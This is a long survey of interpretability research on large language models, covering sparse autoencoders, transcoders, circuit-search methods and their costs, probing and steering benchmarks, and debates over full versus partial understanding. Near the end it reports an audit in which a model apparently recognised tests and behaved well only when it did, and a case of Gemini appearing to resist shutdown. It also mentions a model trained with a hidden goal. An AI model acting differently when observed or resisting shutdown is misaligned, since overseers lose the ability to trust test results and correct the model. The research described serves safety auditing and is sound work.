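In a large model, even a small share of unexplained neurons is a large number. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 131,072 neurons in each of its 40 layers, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). That is about 5.2 million neurons, or 10.5 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles were unexplained, as in the Qwen3-32B audit, 210,000 to 420,000 poles would lack explanations. The attention heads would have no labels, because they don't have neurons.

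### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for mechanisms in a model's weights. It splits the weight matrices into simple components that add up to the original matrices, with only a few components needed on any one input. Because it works on weights, it can cover attention as well as MLP blocks.

A small example shows how this differs from reading neurons. Two neurons compute their values from two inputs:

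neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Both neurons respond to both inputs, so both are polysemantic. Splitting the weights by neuron gives two components, and any input needs both. Splitting them by input gives one component that adds *a* to both neurons and another that adds *b* to neuron 1 and subtracts it from neuron 2. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, only the first component matters. Both splits add up to the same weights, but parameter decomposition selects the split by input because it needs fewer components at a time.

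Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, turns this preference into a training objective. Each component is a matrix u_c v_cᵀ, which reads one direction (v_c) and writes another (u_c). Small auxiliary networks estimate how important each component is on a given input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training then replaces the weight matrix W with

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ

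where each m_c is a random number between g_c and 1. The model's output has to stay nearly the same, and a penalty keeps the importance values low. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may have any strength from 0 to 1, so it passes only if the output doesn't depend on it.

In the example with *b* equal to 0, the second component could have any strength without changing either neuron. If *b* were 2, weakening the component would change both neurons, so its importance would have to rise. Using random strengths is a stricter test than only switching components off, because two components that cancel out would stop doing so once their strengths differed.

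The toy models used in the 2025 experiments have known mechanisms and are far smaller than the language models for which researchers have trained transcoders. The experiments show that the method can find the right components when researchers can check the answer, but they provide much less evidence about whether it works on a matrix with thousands of mechanisms, where the importance estimates could be wrong.

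In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different methods for different parts of the model, with parameter decomposition for attention and a method that finds multidimensional subspaces for the residual stream. He considers MLP blocks already fairly sparse and tractable.

### Models trained to be sparse

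Researchers can also train models to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for a person to inspect.

At a given size, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the open language models in this section have billions of them.

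*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on short children's stories and limits its activations instead of its weights. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule allows only eight to be active on any token. This builds the sparsity of a transcoder into the model itself, so there is no error term.

Its neurons had an average automated interpretability score of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.67, so the limit on active neurons accounts for most of the improvement. The tests with random dictionaries showed that such scores can be high for uninformative reasons, but here the ordinary model provides a direct comparison.

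The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to hunger, and others promote verbs. Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same standard.

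To measure the price of sparsity, the team trained 35 models with different widths and limits. The loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and K is the number allowed to be active. Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. A model can make up for this by becoming about 2.3 times as wide, which Korznikov and colleagues consider affordable.

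The paper's own comparison with ordinary models suggests that sparsity requires eight times as many neurons, rather than 2.3 times. The main sparse model has 32 neurons per dimension, while the ordinary model that reached the same loss has four. Mixture-of-experts models show that extra width needn't increase computation proportionally, but results on children's stories don't show whether factual knowledge or programming would require the same increase in neurons.

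The sparse model can also be used to test dictionaries, because its units are known. An SAE and a transcoder were trained on its middle layer, both with exactly the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Even under these ideal conditions, the better method recovered the model's units only approximately.

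In another experiment relevant to the dispute about superposition, the team trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block responded to a mixture of about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. One combined four patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". These patterns look much more like an arbitrary packing than like variants of one idea.

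Korznikov and colleagues also found that original neurons that often fire together share more of the smaller block's neurons. This is not clear evidence for Cammarata's view that networks group related things, because they measured overlap by how active the smaller block's neurons are, on average, when an original neuron fires. Two original neurons that fire on the same words will overlap by this measure however the block stores them. The experiment also forced one layer into an eighth of its width and trained it only to copy outputs, so it shows that compression can produce superposition, but not how much superposition there is in a language model that learned from text in the usual way.

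## What it costs to analyse a whole large model

After training dictionaries for every layer of a large model, researchers would still have to search for circuits among the latents and work out what those circuits do. This analysis could take more resources than the training.

### The size of the dictionaries

The size of a cross-layer transcoder follows from its design. Suppose a model has L layers and a residual stream of d dimensions, and the transcoder has m latents per layer. Each latent has one encoder direction, so the encoders need L × m × d parameters. A latent in the first layer writes to all L layers and needs L decoder directions, one in the second layer needs L − 1, and one in the last layer needs only one. Leaving out biases, the total is

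parameters = L × m × d + m × d × L(L + 1)/2

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. With 131,072 latents per layer, m × d is about 537 million. The encoders would need 32 times that many parameters, or 17 billion, and the decoders 528 times as many, or 283 billion. The transcoder would have about 300 billion parameters in total, 37 times as many as the model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

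Per-layer transcoders are much smaller because each latent has only one decoder direction, and an SAE with the same number of latents is the same size. The table compares the options for Llama 3.1 8B and for a deeper model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, again with 131,072 latents per dictionary layer.

| Dictionaries | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE or transcoder per layer | 34 billion | 172 billion |
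| Three SAEs per layer | 103 billion | 515 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 301 billion | 3.6 trillion |

In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder is (L + 3)/4 times as large as a set of single-layer transcoders. It gives shorter attribution paths, but its relative size grows with the model's depth.

Software can reduce the cost of training. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source library and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. By the formula above, this transcoder has about 20 billion parameters. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s.

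The library splits the latents between the chips and adds up their partial outputs, so no chip has to hold the whole transcoder. Once few enough latents are active, it also looks up only their decoder directions instead of multiplying by the full decoder. Storing the model's activations in advance avoids recomputing them, but for this run they would have taken about 20 terabytes. Rounding them to eight bits and compressing them reduced this to about 4 terabytes, though Draye and colleagues measured a 12.5% error from the rounding.

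The 300-billion-parameter transcoder would be about 15 times as large and would probably need more data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from Alibaba, used at least 5 billion tokens per model, 17 times as many as the Llama run. If training time grows in proportion to both size and data, training would take about 33,000 GPU-hours. That is half a year on a machine with eight H100s, although a single machine wouldn't have enough memory. This crude estimate suggests that a large company could afford to train one such dictionary for a small model.

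### How many latents rare concepts need

It is much less clear that 131,072 latents per layer would be enough. In the best-known evidence, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and other Anthropic researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that an SAE was likely to have a latent for a concept only if the concept's frequency in the training data was at least about one divided by the number of live latents. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

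By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. An SAE of that size for one layer with 4,096 dimensions would have about 8 trillion parameters.

The rule is a reason to choose the training text carefully. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of chemistry papers, an SAE trained on chemistry papers might need only about a million latents to include it. This helps researchers who know what they are looking for, but for a complete dictionary they would need a specialised one for every subject, including subjects they hadn't thought of.

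A larger dictionary may also not capture more of the model's features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski widened a transcoder from 256,000 latents to a million, the number of latents that reappeared in training with a different seed rose by only about 8%. In Alibaba's SAEs for attention outputs, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. The 2024 rule therefore gives a rough idea of how large a dictionary must be to include a rare concept, but not of how large it must be to describe the model correctly.

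### What public dictionaries cover

By mid-2026, researchers could download SAEs for every layer of several models. The Alibaba paper compares its own collection, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, with four others.

| Collection | Models | Activations covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 32,000–128,000 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000–256,000 |
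| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000–256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | Residual stream | 32,000–80,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and part of 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000–65,000 |

Llama Scope and both Gemma collections also include transcoders. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, while the largest models available to the public have trillions.

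The number of SAEs grows quickly, even for a small model. For the 1.7B model in Alibaba's collection, the researchers trained SAEs at three places in each of 28 layers, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, which would make 336 SAEs if they trained every combination. When they published the paper in June 2026, they had covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8B model and had not released the weights of any of the SAEs.

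In 2025, researchers could still say that nobody had publicly applied dictionaries to every vector space of a model. Whether this remains true depends on which vector spaces count. If only the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks count, several collections cover them all, and Gemma Scope already did in 2024. None of the five collections lists dictionaries for the queries and keys of attention heads or the hidden neurons of MLP blocks, so if those spaces also count, the statement still holds for these collections.

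### Why searching for circuits is hard

After training the dictionaries, researchers have to find out which parts of the model matter for a behaviour. Shilov's team could test every combination of the six "an" neurons because there were only 64 combinations, but each additional neuron doubles that number. With 50 neurons, a computer testing a million combinations per second would need about 36 years. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its attention heads and MLP blocks, so the number of possible circuits has more than 9,600 digits.

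The large number of combinations doesn't prove that the search is hard, because a clever method doesn't have to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any efficient method could exist. One problem it studies is finding a circuit in an MLP that stays within a given size limit and gives the same output as the full network on a single given input.

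They proved that many versions of this task are NP-hard. An efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, for any of these versions would also give efficient methods for a large class of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. The task remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks. For many of the problems, an efficient method can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one.

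These proofs concern the worst case, so they rule out an efficient method that succeeds on every possible network, including artificial ones built to encode a difficult puzzle. A trained language model might have structure that makes its circuits much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is informative about real networks, and point to experiments in which existing search methods returned unfaithful circuits. Those experiments are weak support, because the choice of ablation or metric can also cause such failures.

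Researchers can also look for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of the smallest one. A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful, but its other parts may be superfluous. If researchers removed the network's parts one at a time in a fixed order, some single removal would have to turn a pass into a failure, because the full network passes the faithfulness test and the empty one fails. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 15 tests for 32,000 edges. The resulting circuit could still contain thousands of edges that do nothing.

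*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a stricter standard, local minimality, under which removing any single part breaks the circuit. Its method tests the remaining parts repeatedly until it can't remove any more. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts, so GPT-2's edges could require up to about 500 million tests.

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. In their example, three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is always x₂. Removing any one part gives a wrong answer on some inputs, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the answer correct.

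Hadad and colleagues also make each test much more demanding. They use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous region around each input, instead of running the circuit on sample inputs. They have done this for the kind of image models that researchers use to test verification software, so it is not yet known whether the method could work on a large language model.

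### Cheaper searches

In practice, researchers use methods that aren't guaranteed to find the best circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compares how much computation three of them need on GPT-2 small. The three are ACDC, the gradient-based EAP-IG, and a new agent trained on twelve behaviours to learn by trial and error which edges it can remove. The table shows the size of the circuit each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets.

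| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Mary" task | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| A simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

Once EAP-IG has scored the edges, selecting a circuit takes no further model runs, and for the greater-than behaviour its circuit is almost as small as ACDC's. But for behaviours that depend on many edges, the gradient estimates rank the edges poorly. ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. For recalling capital cities, ACDC's faithfulness never exceeded 0.72.

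The agent is appealing because it could learn to search once and then apply this skill to new behaviours. It found circuits for seven behaviours it hadn't seen, but at least four of these circuits had a faithfulness below 0.9. Additional training on each behaviour improved the circuits but took about 40,000 runs, more than ACDC needs to search from scratch. The original training took about 600,000 runs. Khadka therefore claims no saving in total computation.

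The agent's circuits passed several checks. Ablating them destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size didn't work, although that check is easy to pass because a few hundred random edges rarely form a useful path. The circuits also contained most or all of the components that people had already identified, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement, which is stronger evidence. However, the agent chooses only from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so Khadka had to leave out induction, whose circuit would have required about 16,000 candidate edges.

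*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It records a model's activations on many texts and then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges. The method needs one forward pass per text and no backward passes.

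On the 16 main artificial InterpBench models and the "Mary" task, CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per circuit on average, compared with 49 for EAP-IG. Its circuits differed from the known ones by 3.2 edges on average, compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. The team also repeated Marks and colleagues' experiment on professors and nurses, which involves finding and removing latents related to gender. CircuitLasso was about seven times as fast as the original method on Pythia-70M and eight times as fast on Gemma-2-9B, with slightly better accuracy on profession. These times don't include the manual work of deciding which latents relate to gender. The experiment also used latents from a single layer, so it provides little evidence about tracing circuits through a large model.

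The drawback is that activations can be correlated without one causing the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this connection spurious, probably a result of sentences in the data that contain both. Researchers therefore still need to test each connection CircuitLasso finds by intervening.

CircuitLasso also needs more computation as dictionaries grow. For two layers with D latents each, the computation grows with D², because any latent in the earlier layer could affect any latent in the later one. With 131,072 latents per layer, there are 17 billion possible connections between two layers and about 8.5 trillion across all pairs of Llama's 32 layers. The team has traced a circuit of latents through several layers only in GPT-2 small.

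### Interpreting the results

The transcoder for Llama in the first example would have 4.2 million latents. Someone who spent two minutes labelling each would need about 70 working years. A language model can label them instead, but Korznikov's experiments used up to 115 texts per latent, and at that maximum the model would have to process about 480 million texts.

A latent's label also has to fit its role in a particular circuit. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically has 600 to 5,000 latents and takes an experienced person about two hours to read. To automate the grouping of latents, they have a language model write four or five variations of the original prompt. Their software records where each latent is most active across these variations, then uses fixed rules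 to assign it a role and a name based on that pattern.

For example, one latent in the graph for the Dallas question peaks on "is", "the" or "as" in the variations, but always just before the word "capital". The software therefore labels it as promoting the output "capital", although in the original question it seems to respond to the word "is". The software then merges latents that have the same role and name.

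On the Dallas graph, the software sorted 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight groups and left the rest ungrouped. The resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a published version in which people had sorted 21 latents into five groups. The automatic version accounts for more of the influence on the output, but it uses over 20 times as many latents.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents for one state and amplified those for another, which should change the model's answer to the second state's capital. They could compare the software's groups for Texas with the human ones on swaps from the other 49 states to Texas. The software's groups worked for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Random latents never worked, and the latents with the most influence in the graph worked for only six states.

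| Type of question | Software's groups | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates are somewhat inflated, because for each swap the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for the best strength. The random latents had the same advantage, so the large differences are still good evidence that the groups are meaningful. Success also varied by type of question. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, and it failed on four out of five swaps between painters. They can't tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. All four types are two-step factual questions, tested on one small model, and a successful swap doesn't show that the arrows between groups are right.

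### Mixture-of-experts models and long reasoning traces

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, and their extra neurons make dictionaries much larger. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about nine times as many neurons per layer as Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama transcoder in the first example had nine latents per neuron. At that ratio, the Qwen model would need 1.2 million latents in each of its 40 layers. With 2,048 dimensions in the residual stream, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 2.1 trillion parameters, 60 times as many as the model.

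Training could also require more text. If an expert receives 3% of the tokens, collecting the same number of examples takes about 33 times as much text as it would for an ordinary MLP block. Qwen-Scope includes mixture-of-experts models but avoids these problems by covering only the residual stream, whose size doesn't depend on the number of experts. Its SAEs can show what information passes between layers, but not how the experts transform it or why the model sent a token to a particular expert.

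Reasoning traces, the long texts that many models write before giving an answer, multiply the work of interpretation. An attribution graph usually explains the choice of a single token. At two hours per graph, one person would need about ten working years to read a graph for every token of a 10,000-token trace. Birardi and Paulo's software takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one GPU for short prompts in a model with 2 billion parameters. At that rate, it would need three to six months for the whole trace. Late in the trace, a single graph for Gemma-3-4B could contain up to 16 million active latents, while Hanna and Ameisen kept at most 7,500.

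Researchers could avoid most of this work by analysing only the tokens that determine the answer, but they would first have to find those tokens. They would also have to connect several graphs, because no single graph explains why the model wrote the earlier text. The unexplained share would grow with each added graph. If each had a replacement score of 0.53, like the grouped Dallas graph, a chain of three would account for only about 15% of the influence of the first graph's prompt on the last graph's output.

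## Whether partial understanding is enough

A complete analysis of a large model would take a lot of resources, so it matters how useful an incomplete one is. One way to test this is to use SAEs on a practical task and compare them with simpler tools. Sharkey and colleagues count both predicting what a network will do and achieving a goal with it as signs of understanding. If an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, it should help people detect those concepts or control them.

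### Detecting a known concept

The standard tool for detecting a concept is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers can train one to recognise names of basketball players, for example, by running the model on labelled names and fitting the weights. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe does better when it uses SAE latents instead of the raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text.

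Each SAE probe was a classifier fitted only to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Five other methods, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the raw activations. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

SAE probes could be worse on average and still be the best choice for some tasks. To check this, the team compared two imaginary practitioners, one with only the five ordinary methods and one who could also use SAE probes. For each task, both chose the method that did best on validation data and applied it to new data. The second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly lower on average than the first. Having more methods to choose from can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data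 by luck.

An ordinary linear probe already works well with plenty of clean data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, where a probe can easily pick up accidental patterns. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did no better on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, such as in language, the SAE probe often did worse than the linear probe.

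One reason may be that some latents, judging by their labels, have little to do with the task. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", the top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant latents improved the probe on two of the three tasks where the team tried it. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same project, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team searched hard for a strong alternative.

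In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting prompts that ask for something harmful, a task with a direct safety use. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Many harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in the training set. Other prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

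A linear probe was nearly perfect even on prompts unlike the training data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote the sparse feature circuits paper, disputes that this experiment shows much about SAEs. In his view, even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. Suppose a model has separate concepts for poison, fraud, burglary and a hundred other harms. A probe limited to 20 latents has to leave most of them out, whereas a linear probe can use them all.

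This is a fair objection to the probes with few latents, but it doesn't explain why the team's linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. A perfect reconstruction would have given identical results, so this SAE had lost information needed for the task.

After these experiments, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that the harmful-intent result alone would not have justified this, but that other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They didn't call SAEs useless, as their own had helped them notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as in how often they ended in brackets.

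### Steering towards a known concept

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. They used each method to try to bring a concept into Gemma-2-2B's and Gemma-2-9B's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

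The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores zero, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept at the expense of everything else. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects the concept, again by AUC.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
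| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

"Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It needs only a few labelled examples, and it beat the SAE at both tasks.

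The detection results show that poor labels caused much of the SAE's failure. When the researchers used 144 labelled texts per concept to pick a latent, the SAE's detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But the latents picked this way were no better for steering.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that fire on posts with a given tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Random latents with their published labels did about as badly as before, so the improvement came from the choice and labelling of latents.

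The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench's concepts and the forum tags were probably easier. Prompting also did better on the tags than on those concepts. A more important limitation is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which they found a good latent. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept can't switch to another one when no good latent turns up. The study shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than AxBench suggested, but not that an SAE is likely to have one for a given concept.

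Jørgensen and Hansen's work also provides some evidence that latents can match what a model uses. They selected latents partly by measuring each one's effect on the output, but leaving out this step made little difference, so latents chosen only for where they fire could also produce the matching topic.

### Discovering an unknown concept

In all of these tests, the researchers named the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, researchers can train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, find the latents that best predict clicks, and treat their labels as hypotheses. Movva and others compared this procedure with alternatives such as asking a language model for ideas. The SAE procedure produced more statistically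 significant hypotheses, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

Researchers have used the same approach to compare models. They found latents that fired at different rates on the outputs of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, and this led them to notice that the 13B version was better than the 7B version at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. Researchers have also used SAEs to find that people often preferred toxic responses in data used to train chat models on human preferences. Few researchers would have thought to test for archaic spelling, and a developer would want to know about the preference for toxic responses before training on the data.

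Many of the faults described in earlier sections matter less for these uses because people can check a suggestion without the SAE. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise themselves and count the clicks. It then matters little if absorption stops the latent from firing on some surprising headlines. But such a check catches only false suggestions. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, nobody will learn from it that the concept matters.

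SAEs also helped in an auditing exercise, in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who hadn't been told the goal, tried to find it. That success now looks less impressive because, as Marks acknowledges, searching the training documents by meaning also worked well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) points out that a small share of the documents in the auditors' dataset were obviously suspicious. A model with a real hidden goal might not have such documents in its training data.

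Marks sees more value in another use, acting on a concept when no data isolates it. His example is the experiment on professors and nurses, in which people removed gender-related latents even though the training data couldn't separate gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. He accepts that this weakens the evidence that the method would work on harder problems, but still thinks the argument for it is sound.

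A harder problem of this kind is to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. If the user is right about every question in the data, both models give the same answers. Researchers could look for questions the user gets wrong, but this is difficult when nobody knows the right answer.

### The pragmatic programme

By the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind had come to doubt the goal of complete analysis as well as SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, chooses a measurable proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its reasons for the change include persistent reconstruction errors, components that compensate when researchers ablate others, and the growing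 complexity of models that use tools over many steps.

Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, a surprising improvement on earlier models, probably because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

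This is a strong example of partial understanding being useful. The researchers didn't trace a circuit, and SAEs did no better than the simple vector, yet the result changed what the tests showed about a model that was about to be released. The 8% figure is less certain than the conclusion that 0% was misleading. The direction might also have contained something else that affects misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doubts it happened here.

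Sometimes the simplest method doesn't examine the model's internals. When Gemini appeared to resist being shut down during a maths task, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

The blog post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this programme will favour the wrong work. Methods that study a model's internals require more resources than methods that only read its outputs. If both are judged on the same tasks, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The post makes a related criticism of natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. A reader can't trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the description can contain fabricated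 details.

### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the sparsely trained models, defended the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. One reason he gives is that a model's behaviour often fits more than one explanation, for example when it might be scheming. He also compares interpretability to a debugger, which shows a programmer many false assumptions at once, whereas printing one value at a time reveals them slowly.

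His other reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. In the Sonnet audit, for example, subtracting one direction worked, but nobody can say in advance whether it will work on a successor model that represents tests differently.

Gao also disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with values simulated from their explanations and see how much the model's performance drops. He concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

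His evidence of progress comes from small models. The "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLP blocks. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. But neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. He suggests aiming next for an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and admits that full understanding may be impossible.

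The two programmes disagree more about how many researchers should work on each approach than about which approaches to study. In the post, Gao doesn't ask anyone to stop pragmatic work, and the DeepMind team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Each programme takes up a different part of the test that Sharkey, Nanda and their colleagues proposed. Gao wants to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, while Nanda's team wants to achieve particular goals with the model.

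### Whether assurance requires a complete analysis

The strongest case for a complete analysis concerns safety, and it can be set out in three steps:

1. To be assured that a model is safe, people have to rule out harmful mechanisms that nobody thought to look for.
2. Only a near-complete account of the model can rule them out.
3. Partial circuits therefore can't provide assurance.

Marks suggests that many people valued SAEs as a step towards this kind of exhaustive account, a plan known as "enumerative safety". He says that people who hoped for this have good reason to be disappointed.

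Whether developers have to rule out unknown mechanisms depends on what "assurance" means. They do if it means certainty that a model will never cause serious harm. But they usually need something weaker, such as good reason to think the risk is low given what the model can access and who monitors it. A model that can only draft text for human review can be acceptably safe even if it contains an undiscovered mechanism. This argument weakens as models gain autonomy, because people review fewer of their actions.

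Researchers had worried about models recognising tests for years before it became a practical problem, so they knew what to look for in the Sonnet audit. The audit is therefore not quite an example of an unknown mechanism, but it does show that a mechanism people overlook could make good test results meaningless.

The claim that only a near-complete account can rule out unknown mechanisms is harder to defend, because even a near-complete account may not be enough. The "an" circuit consists of six of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. An account that explained 99.9% of the neurons would leave out about 459, enough for 76 circuits of six neurons each. Even Cammarata's optimistic and much-disputed audit left a larger share unexplained.

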